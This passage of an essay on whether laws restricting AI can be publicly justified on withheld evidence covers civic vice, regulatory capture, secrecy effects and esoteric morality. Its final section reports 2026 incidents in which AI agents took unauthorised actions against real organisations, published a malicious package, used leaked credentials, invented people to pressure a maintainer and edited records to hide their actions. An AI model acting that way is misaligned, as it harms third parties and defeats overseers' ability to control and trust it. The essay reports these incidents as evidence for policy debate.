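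One might still say that Cecilia failed to justify the well to Brianna, even if she is not to blame for failing. Donahue acknowledges this difficulty when discussing a rival proposal, and accepts that anyone who excuses such honest mistakes must explain why they satisfy the public justification principle instead of excusably violating it. Donahue's explanation is that respect depends on the speaker's moral attitude towards her listeners. This is plausible if public reason is mainly about how citizens treat one another, but less convincing if the point is to live under laws one can endorse, because Brianna will have a well on her land for a reason she would reject.

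### Which vices disqualify a speaker

If a public justification need not be an argument that the listener would accept, something else must distinguish Cecilia from Addison. Donahue proposes that a speaker can publicly justify a law only if she is free of substantial civic vice, meaning dispositions that damage a community whose members respect one another as free and equal. What she says must also give her listeners sufficient reason to accept the law, and they must be able to recognise that reason on reflection. Donahue rejects truth as the test because public reason was meant to prevent anyone from imposing a law on dissenters merely because its premises are true. It is also not enough for the law to seem acceptable to the listener, because a good liar can make almost any law seem acceptable.

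The condition requires that a speaker lack serious vices, because requiring positive virtue would be too demanding. People with minor faults, such as putting their recycling in the general waste, can still justify laws. The disqualifying vices include racism, sexism, homophobia, and dispositions to deceive, to be flagrantly careless about evidence by public standards, or to violate the responsibilities of a public role. These vices disqualify a speaker even if nobody has discovered them, so citizens can wrongly believe that she has publicly justified a law to them.

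People may still have good reason to believe a disqualified speaker. Donahue adapts an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which a kidnapper tells a parent to pay the ransom because otherwise the child will die. A friend could decently say the same thing, and the parent would have reason to believe either of them. But the kidnapper's saying it does not morally justify the demand. Johann Frick attributes the difference to hypocrisy, since the kidnapper appeals to the value of a life he is prepared to disregard. Similarly, someone who offers a public justification implies that she wants to treat others only on terms they could accept, but a vicious speaker is disposed to ignore those terms when it suits her. Her testimony can make it rational to think a law is good without making it permissible to impose it on people.

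Donahue also cites Ricky Rosselló, a former governor of Puerto Rico. Mass protests forced him to resign in 2019 after text messages were published in which he made misogynistic and homophobic comments and mocked hurricane victims. The protests show that people do not want a vicious governor. They are weaker evidence that people would think his arguments for a law failed to justify it, since people could remove him and keep the law.

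In practice the condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because citizens usually hear about a law from several people and need only one adequate speaker. A speaker's vices defeat the justification only when citizens have no ready alternative to relying on her.

### Deliberate withholding

Donahue counts corporations and policy research centres as speakers, so an AI company could in principle justify a law on its own word. But Cecilia omits her method because she has a lot to explain and does not expect anyone to mind, whereas a company with a dangerous result has decided that nobody outside the company may see it.

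This matters because Cecilia could show Brianna her evidence. Donahue suggests that readers who worry that Cecilia never offers to do so imagine that she does. Brianna trusts her and has a business to run, so she doesn't take up the offer. In that case, Brianna has chosen to rely on Cecilia. An AI company that considers its evidence too dangerous to publish cannot make the same offer, so citizens have no choice but to rely on the company. It can leave them some of this choice by offering everything else, such as its test methods and the qualifications of the people who ran the tests.

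Deliberate withholding also makes it harder for the speaker to discover that people reject her reasons. Cecilia is willing to drop her plan if they do, which is part of what makes her respectful. An AI advocate may be equally willing, but she hides the evidence from the people who might object to it. Suppose a company counts any answer that an expert finds helpful as a step towards a biological weapon. Some citizens might reasonably think this a poor measure, but the company will never hear their objections if it does not publish the measure. Its willingness to change its mind is then worth much less to them than Cecilia's is to Brianna.

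In two other respects the AI advocate does better than Cecilia. Brianna would reject the simulations if she knew about them, whereas citizens might well accept the company's evidence if they saw it, in which case the law would not rest on reasons they reject. The advocate can also tell people that she is withholding something, so they know they are deferring to her, while Brianna doesn't know that Cecilia has left out anything she would care about. This openness is more respectful but has limited value when the result is a law, because people who decide not to trust the advocate must still obey it.

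A speaker also has to provide more than an assurance, as Cecilia does by explaining most of her case. A company could meet this standard if it argued openly for a restriction and withheld the evidence for only one step, as long as citizens had independent reason to trust it about that step. Even an honest employee could not meet it by saying only that the newest model is too dangerous to train further.

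### The charge of regulatory capture

AI companies also stand to gain or lose money from the laws they propose. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year, meaning that it wants rules to protect it from competition. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that Sacks accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If this accusation of deceit were true, Donahue's condition would disqualify Anthropic as a speaker, even if its warnings were correct. Albergotti, who has many years' experience of judging corporate claims, thought Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern.

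Sacks has also made the charge without questioning the company's motives. The advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that on a podcast in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology. But he said that requiring permission to release models or sell chips was a form of capture "regardless", because it would help big companies and keep new ones out. He made a similar argument on November 30, after Amodei called for a federal law. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a measure of the computation that goes into a model. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred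 times higher, so the rules could cover developers far behind the leaders.

This second version of the charge is a criticism of the law and does not imply that the speaker has any vice. People can assess it without seeing secret evidence, by reading the proposed law and working out who would bear its burdens.

The usual reply is that the companies are asking for limits on themselves. VandeHei and Allen point out that most businesses have fought such limits since the beginning of capitalism, and suggest that perhaps we should believe companies that ask for them. Amodei had already answered Sacks and other critics in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of training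 spending. Kahn adds that food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

A request for limits on oneself is good evidence of sincerity only if the limits would hurt the speaker more than its rivals. Amodei's proposals vary on this. A compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one probably hurts the leader most, since it gives the others time to catch up. Compulsory testing costs small developers proportionately more unless the law exempts them, and Sacks objects that the threshold is too low to exempt them.

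Sacks also questioned whether the companies need a law before they slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, not a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies. His demand resembles Frick's complaint about the kidnapper, because it suggests that the companies are appealing to a danger they are helping to create. But a kidnapper can end the danger by releasing the child, while one AI company cannot end it if its rivals carry on, which is why Amodei wants the limits in law. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks, before any law required it to. A company that accepts the burdens it recommends for others is not guilty of the hypocrisy that worries Donahue, though six weeks is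 a fairly modest burden.

Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more to raise safety standards if it leads the field, but he acknowledges that leading also speeds the field up. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders have to take part of this on trust too, since only the company knows what it could have earned or released.

Outsiders can also compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said publicly that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does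 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but still considers it a very bad sign that the company was offering such weak terms as late as September. Cimino's explanation is believable, and drafting a compromise is not deceitful. But publishing a bill is not dangerous the way publishing a weapon recipe is, and a company that needs people to trust it about secret evidence would do well not to keep other things from them without a similar reason.

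Even an honest company may be a poor judge of its own undisclosed evidence. If it would benefit from a law, it may give its alarming results more weight than its reassuring ones, and publish or mention them more readily, without intending to mislead. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case even if nobody doubts her honesty. Donahue's list of vices does not cover such conflicts of interest, because having an interest is not a vice. Some supporters of regulation make a similar distinction between honesty and interest. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the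 solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A law that depends on withheld evidence needs a speaker who is independent as well as honest. Donahue would arrange citizens' sources so that they never have to depend on a vicious speaker, and citizens have as much reason to want an alternative to a speaker who has a stake in the law. Outside reviewers could be that alternative if companies gave them access to the evidence. Until then, a company's word can more easily justify a law that compels the company to give that access than a law that restricts everyone else.

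### The secrecy heuristic

Donahue would say that people who accept the word of an honest, independent speaker are using their own judgement, because they have good reason to find her credible. Some experiments suggest that they may also be responding to the secrecy itself.

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, people read two policy papers, from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated their quality higher when the papers were described as secret. The third used a single National Security Council document. In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, Van Boven and Judd explain that the two papers were real, dated from 1995,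 and discussed whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They report that people rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labelled secret, and thought decisions based on it were wiser.

Secrecy is sometimes a fair sign of quality. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog about intelligence analysis, notes that the researchers themselves give this as one reason people favour secret information, which can be better than public information, especially in strategic contexts. But the ratings in these experiments changed with the label while the information stayed the same, which is a problem for the claim that trust respects the listener. If people accept a restriction partly because the evidence for it is secret, neither the speaker's argument nor her good character fully explains their agreement. A speaker who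 emphasises secrecy to win agreement this way is manipulating them, which plausibly counts as a civic vice, but an honest speaker may produce the same effect without wanting to.

Cecilia avoids this problem because Brianna does not know that Cecilia has left anything out, so the omission does not make Cecilia's claim more impressive. An AI advocate who follows Thompson and admits to withholding evidence may gain credibility from the admission. She still ought to make it, since the alternative is a deep secret. She can reduce the effect by saying how strong the withheld evidence is compared with what she has published, and by explaining that it is secret because it is dangerous, which does not make it more or less reliable.

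People may react differently to a company's secrets than to a government's, and they don't always welcome government secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents generally disliked secret negotiations, but found them more acceptable if the talks involved sensitive information and less acceptable if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This distinction is sensible, but a company that feared criticism could also say that its information was sensitive. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) draws on two survey experiments to argue that when unnamed officials reveal selected secrets, support for military action can rise because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

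The participants in the two document experiments could read the documents they were judging, so they were more like legislators at a closed briefing than citizens who hear only that a briefing took place. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that officials had found Anthropic's private results on biological weapons disquieting. The officials' reaction became part of the case the public heard, but if secrecy had made the results seem more impressive to them, people who trusted them could not have known.

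## The view that necessity or outcomes can outweigh disclosure

A government might admit that it has given citizens no adequate reason for a restriction on AI, and impose it anyway because the danger is too great. People defend this in different ways. Some think that the government exceeds its authority but that citizens may later be glad it did. Others think the restriction can be legitimate even if citizens cannot know that it is. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think secrecy is right whenever it does more good than openness.

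### Arguments too dangerous to publish

All of these views assume that some true arguments are too dangerous to publish. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best reason to expect such arguments. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably solve global problems together or stop people from preparing terrible crimes, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true,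 but he thinks nobody can be confident that it is false.

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that one could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In his story, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few of them will listen unless he says why, but saying why would spread the knowledge he is trying to contain. A legislature that wanted to restrict nuclear physics would have the same difficulty explaining the restriction to the whole public.

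Many arguments for an AI pause, unlike this case, can be made openly. Someone who fears that nobody could control a superhuman AI can explain why without helping anyone to build one. For a closer parallel, suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that would let a hobbyist with a few graphics cards build a dangerous model that now requires a data centre. The laboratory asks the government to pause AI research and restrict sales of the cards. Even the news that the method exists would be an idea hazard, so the case it could make publicly might be much weaker than its full case.

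Bostrom's hypothesis makes it more likely that such cases will arise, but it does not show that any particular advocate has one.

### Necessity and vindication

Governments often say that they must keep a secret for the state to survive. Poland's government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there between 2002 and 2004, because it saw its alliance with the United States as protection against Russia. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he considers self-preservation the most fundamental business of a democratic government. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that necessity cannot give a government the authority to keep such secrets.

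Defenders of necessity have to weigh survival against citizens' right to hold officials to account. They usually propose that officials must respect the right until the harm of doing so reaches a threshold. Mokrosinska thinks the threshold will keep falling. When an unforeseen threat arises, officials have to decide whether it meets the threshold, and they can always conclude that it calls for a lower one. After the 2015 terrorist attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government used its emergency powers to ban protests at a climate summit two weeks later and put activists under house arrest. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner warned that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

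The legal scholar Mark Tushnet found a similar problem in emergency laws. If a law lists the circumstances in which a government may suspend ordinary rules, a government facing an unlisted crisis can say that the crisis requires it to suspend the list. Mokrosinska concludes that no moral or legal rule can specify what necessity requires. Necessity therefore cannot be a source of political authority, which rests on principles that limit its use.

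This conclusion is probably too strong. The French and British examples show that officials stretch their powers, but they do not show that every rule would fail to restrain them. Self-defence is also an exception to a very serious prohibition, and that prohibition still holds. Mokrosinska replies, following the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, that if people needed a rule to recognise an exception, they would need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end. This shows that people must use judgement at some point, but rules can still limit what they have to judge.

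Mokrosinska does not think a government must therefore let a disaster happen. Its act to prevent one may be vindicated, a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. Justification depends on reasons that people can give before an act and independently of it. Vindication comes afterwards, if the community has no reason, all things considered, to regret the act, even though it remains wrong. People sometimes feel this way about a politician who did something shameful to prevent a catastrophe.

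Vindication therefore gives a government much less than legitimacy would. A legitimate pause is permissible when the government imposes it, whereas officials who hope for vindication have to act first and then wait for others to judge them. How a community would do so is also unclear. Legal scholars have suggested pardons, decisions not to prosecute, and judgement through ordinary politics. Mokrosinska's later *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, leaves open how far a democracy can accommodate such acts without undermining itself.

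Neither essay is about AI. If the government paused research because of the laboratory's cheap training method, this view would treat the pause as exceeding the government's authority, and officials would have to answer for it later. The pause could be vindicated only as a response to that particular danger, and would not set a precedent for pausing research whenever somebody has alarming evidence. Officials would also have to disclose the evidence eventually, because nobody can tell whether to regret a pause without knowing what it was meant to prevent. Even then the pause would be hard to judge, because people would see no disaster whether it had worked or the danger had been imaginary.

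Mokrosinska also defends secrecy by appealing to the authority that valid orders have regardless of their content, rather than to necessity. A pause that a legislature openly enacted on the basis of sealed evidence might have this authority if it respected the rule of law and democratic principles such as equality and self-government. Like Gutmann and Thompson's view, this defence does not cover deep secrets such as the Manhattan Project.

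### Legitimacy that citizens cannot recognise

In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2023) imagines Anthony, a conscript who searches diligently for evidence that the war he must fight is justified, and finds none. The war is just, but only a few politicians and diplomats know why. Brinkmann finds it troubling to force Anthony to fight, but still argues that legitimacy need not be transparent, where a value is transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether something has it.

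The philosopher Fabienne Peter raises what she calls an accessibility objection to theories that make legitimacy depend on facts that may be inaccessible to everyone. On such a theory, a decision might be legitimate even though nobody was able to judge that it was. Peter thinks the main function of legitimacy is to settle what we should do, and a fact that nobody can know can't settle that.

Brinkmann replies that people also use the idea of legitimacy to criticise those in power. Social arrangements affect what people are able to see, so the subjects of an oppressive government may sincerely think it legitimate. If a government were illegitimate only when its subjects could see that it was, the most effective propaganda would protect it from the charge. Brinkmann also argues more directly that extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate and that some people cannot see extreme injustice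 around them, so they cannot always see that a government is illegitimate.

These arguments are more convincing about hidden illegitimacy than about hidden grounds for legitimacy. An advocate of a pause based on secret evidence needs hidden grounds for legitimacy, because she wants the evidence to permit a restriction that would otherwise be wrong. One could consistently hold that a law is legitimate only if people can find out the reasons for it, and that an injustice can make it illegitimate even if they can't see the injustice. Brinkmann comes closer to the advocate's claim by imagining a radical feminist government that has authority over sexists who cannot recognise that authority. But the sexists' own prejudice prevents them from recognising it, whereas Anthony's government has kept its reasons secret.

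Peter's objection may not be much of a problem for the advocate anyway. Brinkmann notes that Peter's view requires only that at least one citizen have access to the grounds of legitimacy. The laboratory's staff and the officials they brief are presumably citizens, so a withheld ground could meet this condition. To exclude secret evidence, the objection would have to require that the people who must obey have access to the grounds.

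Most theorists of public reason want something closer to that, and Brinkmann gives an argument that commits many of them to transparency:

1. A law is legitimate if and only if it is justifiable to every reasonable citizen.
2. If a law is justifiable to a citizen, then the claim that it is justifiable to everyone is also justifiable to her.
3. The first principle is itself justifiable to everyone.
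4. So if a law is legitimate, the claim that it is legitimate is justifiable to each reasonable citizen, and since that claim is true, she could feasibly come to know it.

Rawls arguably accepts all three premises, but Gaus rejects the third. Someone who thinks a pause can be legitimate for reasons that the people subject to it could never discover must also reject a premise, usually the first. They might instead hold the instrumentalist view that power is legitimate when it produces the best results.

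On this view, the pause could be legitimate from the day it began, even if nobody ever published the evidence. But the evidence would have to be true. If the laboratory's method did not work, the pause would lose its only justification, even though officials might sincerely believe in it and enforce it for years without discovering the mistake. Hidden legitimacy is therefore of little use in an argument about whether to have the pause, since any government with secrets can say that its policy may be legitimate for reasons it has not disclosed.

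In *Seeing Justice Done* (2021), the political philosopher Brian Kogelmann finds compelling arguments for requiring that citizens be able to see that their society distributes goods justly, but he also finds significant drawbacks in every interpretation of that requirement.

### Esoteric morality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He realised that publicity affects an act's consequences. A complicated rule with many exceptions might do good if a few enlightened people followed it, but harm if everyone tried to. So it might be right to do or recommend something in secret that would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Philosophers call a morality esoteric if some people ought not to know or believe it. Sidgwick thought the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right should probably be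 kept esoteric too. In the extracts reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he also says there are strong utilitarian reasons for people to keep believing that secrecy cannot make a bad act good.

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. It divides people into an elite who understand why the rules exist and a majority who follow them without reflection. Williams objected that it leaves out the value of a society whose workings its members can understand, and that Sidgwick was deluded about what the members of such an elite would be like.

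De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick and accept even a very unattractive implication of his view. They think it would be right for a surgeon to kill a patient during a brain operation and use the organs to save four other people, but only if the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy. They also think nobody should recommend such acts.

People who openly defend esoteric morality are hard to believe about anything else. Peter Singer once argued that people must give all their surplus wealth to the poor, but in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan he asked for only about 10% of their income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan concludes that Singer almost certainly still holds the stricter view and is hiding it for the greater good. Caplan is too confident, since Singer may have changed his mind or may be stressing what people are likely to do.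 But denying the charge would not help Singer much, because someone hiding his view would deny it too. An AI advocate known to accept the same doctrine could expect similar suspicion.

Moral theories other than utilitarianism can also conflict with publicity. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, points out that common-sense morality requires people to avert a disaster if they can do so with little sacrifice. If the only way to avert one would also cause everybody to stop believing in common-sense morality, common-sense morality would still require people to do it. Any moral theory with a duty to avert disasters therefore violates even a weak publicity condition, which rules out theories that could ever require everyone to stop believing them. Eggleston concludes that the condition is unreasonably demanding, while admitting that such situations are unlikely to arise.

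Sidgwick and his critics were arguing about secret moral principles, but the laboratory is keeping a fact secret. It can still announce the principle that nobody should publish a method that would let hobbyists build dangerous models. Everyone can examine this principle, and it applies to experts as much as to anyone else, so Williams's criticism has much less force against the laboratory. The criticism applies fully to an advocate who thinks the public would panic at her real reason for wanting a pause, and so says the pause is needed to protect jobs.

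In *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), Kogelmann tries to defend a complete ban on officials giving false rationales of this kind, using arguments drawn from Williams. He finds that none of them works and concludes that the ban lacks a compelling justification. Even so, the public justification principle still counts against misleading a citizen who supports a pause to save jobs, because she has no sufficient reason for the pause if it does little for jobs.

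The philosopher Brad Hooker replied to De Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Publicity in morality*, which defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acceptance. Hooker's own theory judges a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it. A rule allowing advocates to mislead the public whenever they expected good results seems unlikely to do well by this standard. People who knew about the rule would stop believing advocates, even advocates who had discovered a real danger.

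Consequentialism could permit an AI pause whose advocates hide even the existence of their evidence and give the public a false explanation. In practice, its own standard makes this hard to justify. A pause involves legislators, officials and company staff, any of whom might reveal the secret. An advocate must weigh the harm of leaving research unrestricted against the loss of trust if the secret gets out, and the risk that, if she is wrong, secrecy will stop anyone from correcting her. For most AI laws, she would do better to admit that she is withholding something.

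### Emergencies whose proof is secret

All three views face the objection that anyone can claim an emergency and say the proof is too dangerous to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations want new laws and one of them has discovered a real danger. It asks for an emergency restriction, and so do about ten of the others, because they are mistaken or stand to gain. A government that cannot tell the claims apart should give each about a one in eleven chance of being true. The government may therefore have good reason to doubt the honest organisation. Claiming a greater catastrophe would not help that organisation, since the others can claim one too.

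The best reply is to make such restrictions temporary and deter false claims. A law could allow a 90-day pause based on sealed evidence and require a fresh vote to extend it. The laboratory would have to file its evidence with a court at the start, so that it could not strengthen the evidence later. After the pause, a panel would examine the evidence and could penalise anyone who had made the claim without reasonable grounds. If the prospect of this review cut the false claims in the example from ten to one, the next claim would have an even chance of being true before anyone had read the evidence.

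A government could still say that the emergency requires it to ignore the time limit, as Tushnet would expect. But it would have to break the rule openly, because anyone can check that 90 days have passed, even though hardly anyone can check whether the emergency is real. Judicial review during the crisis is a weaker safeguard because, as Mokrosinska notes, judges tend to defer to the executive at such times.

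The later panel should consider how good the evidence was when the laboratory presented it, as well as how things turned out. A laboratory that exaggerated weak evidence might be right by luck. Citizens would then have no reason to regret the pause, and Owen's idea of vindication might apply, but rewarding the laboratory would encourage others to exaggerate too. A laboratory that presented strong evidence honestly and turned out to be wrong should not be punished as if it had lied.

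Time limits work less well if a restriction does lasting damage. A large company can resume training after 90 days, but a start-up may have gone bankrupt by then. Time limits, like later assessment, also help little if the danger persists. The government would have to keep renewing the pause until it became ordinary policy, and would then need to justify it with reasons that citizens could examine.

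## The view that the open evidence is enough

Many advocates of limits on AI would say that the dispute about secrecy does not concern them, because they have published their arguments and whatever they hold back only adds detail. If that is true, they need no emergency powers or special theory of legitimacy, because citizens can judge the proposed law as they would any other.

One can test whether the open evidence is enough by removing every withheld ground from the case for a restriction and asking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the case does not depend on the withheld grounds, even if there are many of them. The test works only on a specific conclusion, because the open evidence may overwhelmingly support regulating AI in some way but only weakly support a particular ban. Citizens can also reach different results from the same evidence because they start from different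 beliefs.

### A worked example

Suppose a restriction on AI is warranted if the risk of catastrophe without it is at least 2%, and everyone accepts that threshold. Three reasonable citizens have read the open evidence. Ruth puts the risk at 5%, Sam at 1% and Tess at 0.1%. A laboratory has a test result that it will not publish, and the result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

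To work out what each citizen would think after seeing the result, one has to convert the risks into odds. A risk of 5% means 5 chances of catastrophe against 95 of none, or odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, says to multiply those odds by ten, which gives 10 to 19. That is 10 chances in 29, or about 34%. (Multiplying the percentage itself by ten would give 50%, and would turn a risk of 20% into an impossible 200%.)

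| Citizen | Risk on the open case | Odds | Odds after the update | Risk after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |
| Sam | 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| Tess | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |

Ruth already accepts the restriction without knowing the laboratory's secret, though the secret would alarm her. Tess would reject the restriction even if the laboratory published everything, so she objects to the strength of the evidence rather than the secrecy. Only Sam would change his mind if he saw the undisclosed evidence. The objection that restrictions need disclosed grounds applies to him, because his reason to accept the law would be something he isn't allowed to see.

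That objection succeeds if even one person is in Sam's position. One person in Tess's position is also enough to defeat the law, and disclosure would not change that. An advocate who shows that her case does not depend on secrets has answered Sam's objection but may still face Tess's.

The number of people in Sam's position depends on how strong the secret evidence is. A risk of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, so evidence that multiplies the odds by ten changes the verdict for anyone whose open-case estimate is between about 0.2% and 2%. If the evidence multiplied the odds by only 1.2, it would matter only to people between about 1.7% and 2%. Advocates presumably mean this when they say the withheld material just adds detail. If it multiplied the odds by a hundred, the range would extend down to about 0.02% and include Tess.

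The multiplier has to measure what the secret evidence adds to the evidence people already have. For example, a second log of an incident everybody has read about may be frightening on its own but add almost nothing.

The example is simplified, because people also disagree about the 2% threshold. Someone who builds open models for a living might agree to give them up only if the risk reached 10%. The removal test also covers only secrets that support the restriction, but a laboratory may be withholding reassuring results too. Ruth's estimate would drop below 2% if she saw evidence about two and a half times more likely in a world without the danger than in one with it. She therefore has some interest in disclosure, even though the open evidence is enough for her.

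### Saying what one believes

Advocates can also pass the removal test by arguing in public for something milder than they privately believe. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt to AI progress, accused much of the AI safety community of this in 2023. They had met researchers, investors and politicians who thought work towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but who judged that politically impossible and endorsed something more modest to be taken seriously. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company may keep building stronger models as long as it meets safety conditions it has set in advance.

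According to Leahy and Gabe, people who privately thought that everyone had more than a 10% chance of dying if AI progress continued praised these policies much more loudly than they stated that belief. Leahy and Gabe then heard many times that hardly any experts agreed with them about stopping. They call such concealment lying, whatever the motive, and also think it is bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak. They concede that an honest person may lose influence in the short term.

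One reader replied that most people would call this misleading, not lying, and that campaigning for a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she does not hide her preference for $20. The reader is right about second-best policies, and there can be a good case for one on openly stated grounds. But citizens who can't judge the technical arguments will partly go by what experts seem to believe, and they will be misled if the experts take public positions for tactical reasons.

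An advocate who says that the open evidence is enough should be prepared to publish her actual conclusion and how confident she is in it, even if she cannot publish everything that led her to it. Information hazards don't justify withholding either, because an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that a researcher thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

Leahy and Gabe thought the clearest public calls for a stop had come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve. The developers don't choose its goals directly and can't read them from the numbers. Its goals may match what training rewarded only while it is being trained. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar, which supplied energy, and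 people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none. An AI far more capable than us, with goals even somewhat different from ours, would have reason to take resources we need and would be able to.

Each step of the argument is a claim about how training works or what a very intelligent system would do, and a critic can attack it without seeing anything that MIRI has withheld. MIRI's difficulty is that citizens like Tess have read the argument and find it far-fetched. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an international halt, but it has nothing to do with secrecy.

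### The incidents of 2026

For years, people often rejected MIRI's argument because it is mostly theoretical. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". He explained that Anthropic had earlier supported little more than transparency laws because nobody could yet see what form the dangers would take, and rules written too soon might miss them. He now wanted compulsory outside testing for four kinds of risk and a government power to block models that failed. His best evidence concerned one of the four, cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

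Evidence of AI acting on its own came within weeks. Anthropic reported at the end of July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises, and it later found a fourth case. In each exercise, the company had asked the model to find hidden text on a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

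Anthropic at first attributed the incidents largely to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable. They concluded that it had been reading the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

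This reversal is a good argument for publishing the raw material. People who relied on the July summary had accepted a reading that its authors abandoned less than two months later. Anthropic has now released the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the new reading. For the other three incidents, the public has only the company's descriptions, though METR has confidential access to the transcripts and the staff.

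Some people suspected the companies of seeking publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins when OpenAI had fewer. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that other commentators wondered whether the developers were showing off their new tools.

That suspicion is harder to sustain about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, because its own account embarrasses it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, although it accounted for only 43 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented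 several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic had said that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in the company's own four incidents. An outside tester with less to gain worked with the same model and found worse behaviour, in an agent that did try to hide what it had done. Citizens therefore have evidence from two sources.

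AISI is careful about what this proves. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the usual safety filters, and not told them what they must not do online. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the task by legitimate means. AISI cannot say how often agents would behave like this elsewhere, or when they understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

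Even with these reservations, the open evidence is enough for some rules. Almost any reasonable citizen could accept a requirement that companies isolate dangerous tests from the internet and watch them as they run. A critic of any stricter law could fairly cite Anthropic's own belief that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

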